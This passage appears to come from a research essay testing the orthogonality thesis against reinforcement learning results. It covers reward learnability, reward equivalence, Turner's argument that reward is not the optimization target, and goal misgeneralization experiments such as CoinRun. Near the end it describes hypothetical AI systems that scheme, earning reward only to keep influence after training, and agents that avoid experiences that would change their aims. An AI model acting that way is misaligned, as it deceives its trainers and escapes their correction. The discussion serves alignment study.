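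On the nine hand positions, premise 1 looks strong for separately trained specialists but weak for a single agent. Tirinzoni and colleagues' agent also wasn't trained from scratch in the relevant sense, because human movement guided what it learned.

Some of the general agent's shortfall may come from its style of movement. Fifty people watched clips of the agent and the specialists on the same tasks. They judged that both carried out the reward tasks about equally often, but found the general agent more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialist in 4%. The specialists did whatever maximized the reward function. The general agent also tended to move like a person, which lowered its score wherever human-like movement earned less reward.

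*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) brought the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. One policy makes the robot adopt poses, copy movements and pursue reward functions without retraining. Here too the policy maximises more than the prompted goal, because fixed terms in its training favour human-like movement and penalise things such as pushing a joint to its limit, which could damage the hardware. In simulation, the deployable version earned an average return of 222 on the reward tasks, about three-quarters of the 299 earned by an idealised version that could see the simulator's full state and never faced changes in physics. The difference reflects how much return was lost to limited sensing and to making the policy robust. Measuring the loss from generality would require a comparison with policies trained for single tasks.

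### Deeper networks and harder targets

A general agent's failures may also be due more to its size than to the goals. Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained goal-conditioned agents with up to 1,024 layers from scratch, in ten environments with robot arms, ants and humanoids. Without demonstrations or a designed reward, the agents learned to judge whether a state and a goal belong to the same stretch of experience, and then to choose actions that make the goal likely.

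The measure is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its target.

| Environment | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easier pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, long winding maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

With four-layer networks, the humanoid barely learns to reach targets, while the ant in its hardest maze does far better. With 64 layers, the humanoid does better than the ant. A ranking of tasks by difficulty can therefore depend on the size of the network, and the same could be true of a ranking of rewards.

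Network depth also mattered for goals within a single environment. Wang and colleagues trained ants in a U-shaped maze with starts and targets at most 3 units apart, then tested them on targets up to about 6 units away. Shallow networks reached only the nearest of these. The 64-layer networks sometimes reached the farthest, which requires combining short trips into a longer one. In another maze, the shallow network's value estimates tracked straight-line distance to the target even when a wall stood in between, while the deep network's tracked distance along the corridor.

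All these goals are places to reach, a much narrower range than Tirinzoni and colleagues' prompts. The deep networks beat other goal-conditioned methods in eight of the ten environments, but these comparisons don't show how they would perform against single-goal specialists. Adding depth also increased the training time for the humanoid on open ground from an hour and a half to 11 hours. When the agents learned from fixed recordings instead of exploring for themselves, extra layers mostly didn't help and often made performance worse.

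### What the agents know but can't use

Frans and colleagues' goal-reaching ants were very bad at moving in a given direction. They may never have learned the relevant facts about their bodies, or they may have learned them but been unable to apply them to a new kind of request. Letcher and colleagues ran relevant experiments using their method for finding the world model that best fits an agent's Q-values.

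The main test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents trained on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip to a certain point, and no reward depended on how fast the joints were moving. The agents' Q-values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57 against the true values. The world model recovered from them was far better, with an error of about 0.0001, and it was accurate about speed as well as position. How soon the fingertip arrives depends on how fast the arm is already swinging, so accurate values for position goals have to take speed into account.

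Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, for three kinds of goal the agent had never practised: a fingertip position twice as far out, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint speeds. In the real simulator, all three policies performed close to the best possible. The original agent had no input for specifying a joint speed, and a separate procedure had to extract its knowledge and do the planning. The experiment shows that training on position goals stored enough information about the arm to plan for quite different goals.

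A second environment, MountainCar, allowed a direct comparison between agents with different goals. In it, a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The world models recovered from the two agents were nearly identical, about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. This is the most direct experimental support so far for the idea that what an agent learns about its world needn't depend on its rewards.

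The same figure shows that the agents shared most of their mistakes. If their models were alike only because both had learned the truth, their remaining errors should have been unrelated, and the models would have been about as far from each other as from reality. Some of the similarity may therefore come from what Letcher and colleagues held constant, such as the learning algorithm and the extraction procedure, and not from the valley. The environment is also tiny. Its only two variables are position and speed, and an agent cannot control either without understanding the other. An agent rewarded in one part of a large environment could remain ignorant of the rest.

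Across Reacher networks of different depths and widths, an agent's return had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of its recovered model and 0.95 with the success of policies planned inside that model on unseen goals. These figures compare network sizes in one environment with the same four goals. A larger network could improve both return and model accuracy without either causing the other, and the correlation doesn't show whether agents with equal returns on different goals would have equally accurate models.

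## Why some reward functions are harder to learn than others

Agents that can be given any goal do well under some rewards and badly under others. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert reviews in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), explain why some unevenness is unavoidable. They concern search problems, in which an algorithm tests one point after another, looking for a good value. All algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to points. Even when the aim is to find low values, an algorithm that moves toward lower values does no better on average than one that moves toward higher values, because the points it has tested carry no information about the rest. An algorithm beats random guessing only to the extent that it suits the problems it is used on.

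The no-free-lunch theorems, which say that all search methods perform equally well on average, hold only for certain sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a finite set of functions: shuffling a function's values among the points must always produce another function in the set, and every function in the set must be equally likely. The rewards that people write rarely form such a set. For example, shuffling the values of a reward for being further north produces a patchwork that nobody would have written. For functions of real numbers, such as a robot's joint angles, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorems fail except in a few extreme cases. So someone who claims that a method can learn "any reward" must mean any reward in some structured family, and successes within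 one family are weak evidence about another.

### Random noise as a test

The theorems don't fully apply to reinforcement learning, because they cover only points the algorithm has not tested. An agent collects most of its return by going back to good places. If it remembers the best cell it has found and stays there, it will usually beat an agent that keeps wandering, even when each cell's reward is drawn independently at random.

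In small worlds, random rewards often make the best policy trivial. Suppose the world is deterministic, the agent may stay put, and the reward depends only on the cell where a step ends. At least one best policy is then to go to one cell and stay there, because an agent that circled through several cells would do at least as well by stopping at the best of them. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts in cell 3 has only five behaviours that can be optimal, apart from ties. With rewards of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, for example, it should go to cell 4 and stay. A thousand random reward functions would therefore give this agent at most five different tasks.

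A larger world doesn't necessarily make noise more demanding. On an open grid, 61 cells lie within five moves of the agent. If each pays an independent random amount between 0 and 1, the best of them pays about 0.98 on average, so the agent can ignore everything further away. (For a robot that has to balance, staying put may itself take skill.)

The same noise is very hard for an agent that has to work from a short description of the reward. Frans and colleagues avoid using such noise in training, citing the no-free-lunch theorem.

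A rough calculation shows how much reward an agent can lose by using a short code. Suppose 100 cells have independent rewards drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent's code records only the average reward in each of ten blocks of ten cells. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that such an agent does best, on average, by acting optimally for the mean of all the reward functions that share its code. In this example, it should go to the block with the highest average, which yields about 0.49 per step. The best single cell yields about 2.51. An agent trained only on this reward function could find that cell and stay there, so a generalist can miss most of the reward that a specialist would easily learn to get.

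An agent trained on noise can still learn useful features, according to Ollivier, because the environment's transitions between states have structure even if the rewards have none. Ollivier shows that successor features already assume that rewards are pure noise. However, training only on noise or similar dense rewards can produce unexpectedly narrow features. Ollivier thinks a mixture of noise, smooth rewards and rewards at a few target states has the best chance of covering the tasks an agent will later face.

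### When two rewards set the same task

Two rewards that look different may set the same task. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if a combination of two changes turns one into the other. One change multiplies every reward by a positive number λ. The other, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

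new reward = λ × old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose the agent goes from A to B to C. With the usual discounting, shaping adds

γΦ(B) − Φ(A) + γ(γΦ(C) − Φ(B)) = γ²Φ(C) − Φ(A)

The potential of B cancels out. As the path gets longer, the term for the last state approaches zero, leaving only −Φ(A), which no action can change. Equivalent rewards therefore have the same best policies, whatever effects the actions have.

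Shaping can make a task much easier to learn. In the corridor with the reward in cell 5, let each cell's potential be the best return available from it (7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 and 10 for cells 1 to 5). Moving right from cell 3 now earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, staying earns −0.9 and moving left earns −1.71. In every cell the best moves earn 0 and all others earn a negative reward, so the agent only needs to consider the next reward. Every reward function has an equivalent of this kind. But to write it down, a designer needs to know the best returns, which training is meant to find.

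Gleave and colleagues also measure the distance between rewards that are not equivalent. Their EPIC distance first removes the effect of shaping, then correlates the two rewards over a broad sample of transitions. If the correlation is ρ, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, a reward and its negative are at distance 1, and two uncorrelated rewards are at about 0.71. If the distance is small enough, the best policy for one reward also earns nearly the best return under the other, provided the sample covers the transitions that each reward's best policy makes. Experimenters could use these distances to check whether ten successes came from different tasks or from variations on the same task.

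Two reward functions can also share a best policy without being equivalent. Suppose one ranks three places A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either one, and the difference affects its behavior only if A becomes unreachable.

### One best policy, many learning speeds

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) tested how much learning speed varies among reward functions with the same best policy. They used a small textbook grid with a goal, a patch of lava and moves that go the wrong way 20% of the time. They drew about 10 million reward functions, giving each state a random reward between −1 and 1, and kept the roughly 5,000 (0.05%) whose best policy matched a chosen route to the goal.

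This figure counts the random rewards for which the chosen policy is best. It is not a success rate for learning, because the other rewards have other best policies and Sowerby and colleagues didn't train agents on them. It does show that when rewards are drawn at random, some policies are best more often than others. The grid has nine cells where the agent chooses among four moves, which allows 262,144 policies. If each were equally likely to be best, only about 38 of the 10 million rewards would have matched the chosen one.

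Sowerby and colleagues then ran Q-learning, a standard method that updates its Q-values after every step, for 10,000 steps on each of the 5,000 rewards. They counted how often the agent's preferred action matched the target policy, and the counts varied widely. The agent tended to learn faster from rewards that require less foresight, meaning those that would still favour the target policy if the agent discounted the future much more steeply.

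One comparison uses a chain of cells with the goal at the far end. The first reward function gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the second gives −1 for every step until the agent arrives. With 60 cells and a discount of 0.95, the goal reward is worth about 0.05 at the start, and wasting a step there lowers that value by a twentieth, or about 0.0024. Under the step penalty, the same wasted step lowers the return by 0.0485. Agents learned faster with the penalty.

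Yet the two rewards are equivalent, because every path's return under the penalty equals 20 times its return under the goal reward, minus 20. Sowerby and colleagues describe a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which found that the time to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward, but only with the square of that number under a step penalty. The difference comes from the learner's Q-values, which all start at 0. Under the goal reward, the learner has no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance. Under the penalty, every action it tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores. It would explore in the same way under the goal reward if its Q-values started at 1.

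More frequent rewards don't always speed up learning. When Sowerby and colleagues placed markers on every third cell of the chain and reduced the penalty there from 1 to 0.7, the agent learned more slowly than with no markers. It learned faster when the rewards at the markers rose towards the goal. A reward that differed in every cell, but made good and bad moves almost equal in value, did much worse than a carefully designed one.

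### Rewards that exploration rarely finds

The hardest rewards resemble a combination lock. If an agent chooses among three moves at each of ten steps, only one of the 59,049 possible sequences may earn any reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that no learning algorithm can avoid this kind of exhaustive search in the worst case. In this example, an algorithm has to try about half the sequences for an even chance of finding the right one.

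Most benchmark tasks are much easier. Laidlaw and colleagues compiled complete tables of 155 deterministic environments based on Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid puzzles. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest Q-value under a random policy, meaning the highest expected total reward if it acted randomly from then on. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found the best policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

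The original corridor has the property, since the value of a cell under random behaviour rises steadily towards cell 5. If the agent also loses 2 points of reward for each step that ends in cell 4, going to cell 5 is still best, with a return of 7 from cell 3. But random behaviour enters cell 4 so often that moving right from cell 3 now has the lowest Q-value of the three moves under that behaviour. To find that moving right is best, the agent has to compare every sequence of four moves followed by random behaviour. The change in reward has made the same best behaviour harder to discover, even though the corridor itself is unchanged.

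The effective horizon turns this into a measure of difficulty. Suppose an agent tries every sequence of k moves, follows each with random behaviour m times, and averages the returns. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

k + log m (in base A)

for the cheapest k and m that give at least an even chance of finding the best policy. An episode of T steps then requires about T² × A^(effective horizon) steps of experience. For the lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct move earns 1, it hardly grows with the length of the episode. It stays just as short if the environment withholds these rewards and pays the total at the end, because a correct first move still raises the average return. Partial credit therefore matters more here than prompt payment.

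Estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed in the environments it solved, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. Laidlaw and colleagues also made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid rewards. For these, the predicted changes in learning time had a correlation of only 0.48 with the actual changes for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, so the measure accounts for only part of what makes a reward easy to learn. It also ignores generalisation between similar states and applies only to deterministic environments with a fixed list of actions.

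The effective horizon depends on what the agent can already do. An agent that starts with a useful policy may quickly find a reward that one starting with random behaviour would never reach. Dung's exception for rewards that an agent receives too rarely therefore depends on the learner as well as the reward, and it could cover fewer rewards for agents with better starting skills.

A designer can also make a demanding reward easier to earn, but the agent may then learn something else. In *The RL Perceptron* (2023), Patel, Lee and colleagues analyse a learner that makes a series of two-way decisions and is rewarded only if all are correct. With 13 decisions, an untrained learner succeeds about once in 8,192 attempts, and its performance stays flat for a long time before jumping. If the reward requires fewer correct decisions, learning starts sooner but ends at a lower accuracy, because the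 reward also reinforces some mistakes.

Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a version of the game Bossfight, where the agent survives by dodging projectiles. Agents trained with four lives improved faster than those trained with one, but the one-life agents eventually did better when both had a single life. Extra lives make the reward easier to learn, but unlike potential-based shaping, they change the task.

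### Goals that behaviour barely affects

Some rewards are hard to learn because the agent's choices have little effect on them. Many zero-shot methods train an agent on rewards of the form r = φ·z, where φ is a list of d features and the task vector z points in a random direction. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that such rewards can become less useful for distinguishing between policies as d grows, a problem the paper calls signal dilution.

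Let ψ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects, so that its expected return is J = ψ·z. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of ψ across policies, which records how much policies differ along each feature and how these differences go together. For a fixed task,

variance of J across policies = zᵀΣz

The vector z has length 1, so the squares of its d entries add up to 1. No direction is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the product of two different entries averages 0. Only the diagonal of Σ contributes to the average:

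average variance of J = (sum of the behavioural variances) / d

Suppose policies can differ in three directions in feature space, with a variance of 1 in each. With three features, the variance along a random reward direction averages 3/3 = 1. With 50 features, it averages 3/50 = 0.06, because a random direction in 50 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the three that the agent can influence.

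Bendib and colleagues add that the average falls to 0 as d grows without limit. This requires the summed variance to grow more slowly than d. They assume that new features capture ever finer detail, so their variances shrink towards 0. If every new feature instead described something else that the agent could control equally well, the sum would grow in proportion to d and the average would stay at 1.

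Low variance isn't a problem in itself either, since multiplying every reward by 4 would raise the variance from 0.06 to about 1 without changing the task. Dilution makes learning harder when training errors don't shrink along with the signal. For example, the other 47 features may still change the reward from moment to moment for reasons that have little to do with which policy is better.

To address this, they draw training goals from behaviour. They cut random stretches from recordings of a simulated body, add up the discounted features in each stretch, and use the resulting direction as a task vector. They then fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and sample from it. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing tasks.

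| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Short stretches of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Smooth distribution fitted to short stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Across several methods of learning the features, drawing training tasks from recorded behaviour raised zero-shot performance by 20% on average. With 750 or more features, agents trained on random directions almost failed on the cheetah and the walker, while agents trained on behavioural tasks did much better. But for the four-legged robot, drawing tasks from whole recordings gave worse results than using random directions, because the recordings consisted mostly of failures.

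All the test tasks were recognisable movements such as walking, running and jumping. The experiment therefore shows that practice on achievable goals prepares an agent for other achievable goals better than practice on random goals. Bendib and colleagues didn't test how well either kind of agent pursued random goals. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because if all policies earn nearly the same return, even the best policy scores little better than random behaviour.

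### Goals that no reward expresses

Experiments with random rewards leave out any goal that a reward function can't express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study what a reward can express if it depends only on the current state, action and next state. They represent a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

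Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms, and either arrangement is acceptable. No reward based only on the room and the button can express this task. If such a reward makes both arrangements optimal, then both colours must be optimal in both rooms, so pressing red every time is also optimal. The instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid is impossible to express for a similar reason.

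Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in worlds with a handful of states. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less similar.

But the limit depends on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that Abel and colleagues consider only rewards based on the environment's original states. If the state also records the last colour pressed, a reward for changing colour expresses the two-room task. The agent then has more states to learn about, and a reward that depended on its whole history could require an enormous number of them.

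### Whether hard rewards count against the thesis

On one view, these results refute the training reading of the orthogonality thesis, which says that real training methods reach almost any pairing of skill and goal with similar ease. Some rewards take exponentially more experience to learn than others. An easier equivalent reward always exists, but a designer may have no way to find it. People can shape a reward for walking because they know roughly how walking goes. Nobody knows as much about how to achieve a goal drawn at random, and calculating the ideal potentials means solving the task first. Shortcuts that require less knowledge, such as rewarding partial success, can teach a different goal. Training could then easily instil only those goals that people understand or that untrained behaviour already comes close to achieving, so attainable skill would depend systematically on the goal.

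The opposing view is that the results concern the signals agents learn from, not the goals the thesis is about. The goal reward and the step penalty set the same task, yet one can take exponentially longer to learn from. If difficulty can vary that much while the goal stays fixed, slow learning under some reward is poor evidence that its goal is incompatible with skill. The lock is hard because the agent doesn't know which sequence earns the reward. If an agent has an accurate world model and is told which final state is rewarded, it can work backwards from that state to find a path. Hindsight replay also separates the signal from the goal, since an agent can practise reaching a state where it has never earned a reward.

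Premise 1 is false as written, because the same method with the same amount of practice does not reach similar skill under all reward functions. A revised premise could say that similar skill is attainable for very different goals if each has a good teaching signal. The specialists that Tirinzoni and colleagues trained on nine hand positions fit this version, since their rewards followed one pattern and their returns were nearly equal. But people chose those goals and knew how to write a helpful reward for each. A stronger test would draw goals at random, allow the same effort for designing each signal, and include that effort in the total needed to reach a given skill.

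The revised premise must also account for the experience needed to learn a world model. An agent that can be told its goal doesn't have to search for the reward, but it has already needed extra experience to prepare it for every reward.

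## Whether a trained policy wants what it was rewarded for

A good teaching signal for every goal might save premise 1, but it would not support premise 2. The experiments so far vary the reward function. The argument treats each new reward as a new goal, which is justified only if an agent trained on a reward function R ends up with R as its final goal, or at least with a goal that changes when R changes.

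### What reward does during training

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, show the difficulty most clearly. The agent acts, and the training program then adjusts the network to make some of those actions more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment for each action is

change in settings = step size × return × direction that makes the action more likely

The return affects how much training adjusts the policy, but it does not appear in the finished policy, which takes in observations and outputs actions. In the five-cell corridor, the finished policy is a list of five moves. An agent that has learned to move right will keep moving right after someone switches the reward off.

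In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues more generally that deep reinforcement learning will not usually produce a reward optimiser, meaning an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek presses, so it has no reason to start. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to do that instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

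Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded place contains the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Some learning methods are proven to end up with the reward-maximising policy, but the proofs assume thorough exploration, which is impractical for a real robot because trying every action would soon destroy it.

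Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Turner's essay that reward and task completion rarely match perfectly, so a system that understands its situation well will earn more by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favour choosing actions for their expected reward. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will like best. Steve Byrnes replied to Christiano that an agent might come to want task completion early on, while reward and task completion still match. If the agent was clever enough by the time they stopped matching, it could avoid the experiences that would change its aims.

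This disagreement matters less for the simple agents trained on arbitrary rewards. A maze-running network probably doesn't represent its reward signal separately from the maze, so Turner's account seems to describe it better. Christiano's objection is stronger for systems that have learned how their developers train them.

### Planners that calculate reward

In 2023 Turner added a note that the argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods. Planners are different. The corridor planner, for example, chooses plans by their return, using a list of rewards that can be replaced, and Turner accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that an algorithm that searches possible futures for the highest reward does optimise reward, and that more searching brings its choices closer to the true maximum.

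But many practical planners are hybrids that search a limited number of steps ahead and then rely on learned estimates of how good the resulting position is. Suppose a corridor planner learned its estimates when cell 5 had the reward, and someone then changes its reward list so that only cell 1 has one. Starting in cell 3, the planner scores a plan by adding the new rewards along the way to the old, discounted estimate for the last cell.

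| Steps searched | Going to cell 1 and staying | Ending in cell 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.80 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 7.02 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 7.22 | 6.56 |

The planner plans toward its current reward when it has four steps of search, but still favors the old destination when it has three or fewer. Whether a hybrid aims at its reward therefore depends partly on how far it can search.

AlphaZero is a hybrid of this kind. After Tomašev and colleagues made stalemate a win, it would take a stalemate instead of checkmate, as one would expect of a system that tracks its reward. But its network had also learned its estimates under the new rule, so the search and the estimates agreed, and we can't tell from the result which of them was responsible.

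### Skilled agents that pursued something else

The best-known experiments on premise 2 date from 2022. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but it was placed at random in the test levels. There, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

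An agent running through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects needs to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down indefinitely with the coin to its left.

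*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added cases from other settings. The first three rows of the table come from Langosco and colleagues and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

| What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the corner |
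| Reaching a yellow diagonal line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Opening chests, when keys were scarce | Keys were plentiful | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Collecting apples and avoiding monsters, for 25 steps | Episodes lasted 200 steps | Went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
| Visiting spheres in the right order, alongside an expert | The partner visited them in a bad order | Followed the partner and scored far below random behaviour |

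The last case comes closest to a direct test of Turner's claim. The agent received its past rewards as an observation, so in principle it could have noticed the penalties and looked for a better order, but it kept following the other agent. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a loss of skill rather than a change of goal.

A single agent can have several candidate goals. The CoinRun agents contained an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it ran straight through, past the spot the critic rated highest.

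We can't use most of these experiments to estimate how often training goes wrong in this way. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to display the failure.

### What the wrong goals do to the argument

The CoinRun agents kept their skill while pursuing something other than the coin. This somewhat supports the idea that skill and goals are separable, because the same running and jumping would have worked equally well for an agent seeking the coin. But it also shows that an agent's goal can't be inferred from the reward it was trained on, so counting the rewards used in training doesn't tell us how many different goals the agents have.

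A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are identical in every training level, so training on either with the same random seed would produce the same agent. An experimenter who reported these as two goals pursued with equal skill would be counting one result twice. Random rewards carry a similar risk, because many of them are maximized by going to one place and staying there.

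Someone could repair the argument by replacing the reward with whatever goal best describes the agent's behaviour in new situations. That would require testing each agent in altered environments, but the Pong and AlphaZero comparisons tested agents in the games they had trained on. The repaired argument would also cover fewer goals, because the substitute goals in these experiments all correlated with reward in training. They are therefore no evidence that training can combine skill with an arbitrary goal.

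It is also unclear whether the agents had goals at all. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. They describe a psychology test in which an experimenter moves the water that a rat has learned to find in a maze. It is evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops going to the old place, whereas its behaviour looks more like a habit if it carries on. By this standard, the corridor agent that always moves right is plainly acting from habit. The CoinRun agent failed the test with respect to the coin, but it coped with levels it had never seen, which it could not have done by memorising a sequence of moves.

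Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, on which behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it achieves that goal well there, whether or not the system represents or desires the goal. This is close to Dung's thin sense of having a goal. The drawback is that goals become relative to a setting. In the training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with both seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level, and only the test levels distinguish the two goals.

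### Predicting the goal from the whole of training

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a more systematic remedy, which is to minimise the largest shortfall from the best possible return in any level. Ordinary training instead maximises the average return over all levels. If the coin lies away from the end in one level in a thousand, always running to the end barely lowers that average, so a nearly optimal agent may never learn to do otherwise. Under minimax regret, the shortfall in that one level counts in full, however rare such levels are.

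The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward across levels, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised levels, although they didn't always find a policy that minimised the largest regret. These methods also depend on being able to generate levels in which the intended goal and its substitutes call for different behaviour. For a reward drawn at random, nobody may know the substitutes in advance.

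Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's whole training history predicts its preferences. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 went on to train on a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. For each of the 276 pairs of objects, they recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 runs.

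The choices were fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, much like a chess rating. In pairs left out of the calculation, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents were never trained to choose between objects in this way, so their preferences need not have formed such an orderly ranking.

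However, the ranking did not depend only on the last reward. Agents remained somewhat attracted to the first object's features after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. Two agents that finished training on the same reward function could therefore have different preferences, which contradicts premise 2.

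Brown and Young also built a simple model that accurately predicts these preferences from the sequence of training stages. So an agent's goals may follow predictably from its training, but from the whole training history rather than the reward function alone. The relationship also varies with the set-up. In their mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem.

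### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Several goals can fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, even when that behaviour is known perfectly. Suppose reward A gives 1 for each step that ends in cell 5 of the corridor, and reward B gives the same plus 0.6 for each step that ends in cell 1. Under reward B, an agent in cell 1 could collect 6 by staying there forever or 7.29 by walking to cell 5. The best policy under both rewards is therefore to always move right, and an observer could not tell the two agents apart.

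| Situation | Best behaviour under A | Best behaviour under B |
|---|---|---|
| Original corridor | Move right | Move right |
| A wall blocks the way into cell 5, agent starts in cell 4 | Anything, since no reward is available | Go to cell 1 and stay |
| Discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9, agent starts in cell 1 | Walk to cell 5 | Stay in cell 1 |

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from the choice of scale for the rewards, which is harmless. Rewards A and B express different incentives, but the original corridor happens not to reveal the difference. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a few to tell such incentives apart. Even then, the observer cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because such an agent might act exactly as one with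 a goal would.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reach a similar result for agents whose training also encourages some randomness. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it pursue that reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The last row of the table shows why changing the discount factor can help.

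These results assume that the agent pursues one fixed reward, as well as its method allows, in every environment where the observer puts it. Real agents don't always meet this assumption. If the CoinRun agent does badly in a new level, it may be pursuing a different goal or it may lack the skill to play that level, and the mathematics of optimal agents can't be used to determine which.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the ambiguities about a reward that remain even with unlimited data from a single environment. For example, the reward for an event that can't happen in that environment can take any value. An agent might value such an event enormously, and no amount of watching it in training would reveal this. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless when every candidate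 reward leads to the same result for the purpose at hand. But it does harm when the purpose is to identify an agent's final goal, because a claim about that goal is partly a claim about situations the agent has not yet met.

### Motives that survive the same training

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply this point to highly capable systems. In their model, training strengthens those patterns inside an AI whose behaviour causes training to strengthen them. At least three kinds of motive could do equally well:

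- A reward-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and earns reward so that it will keep its influence after training.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

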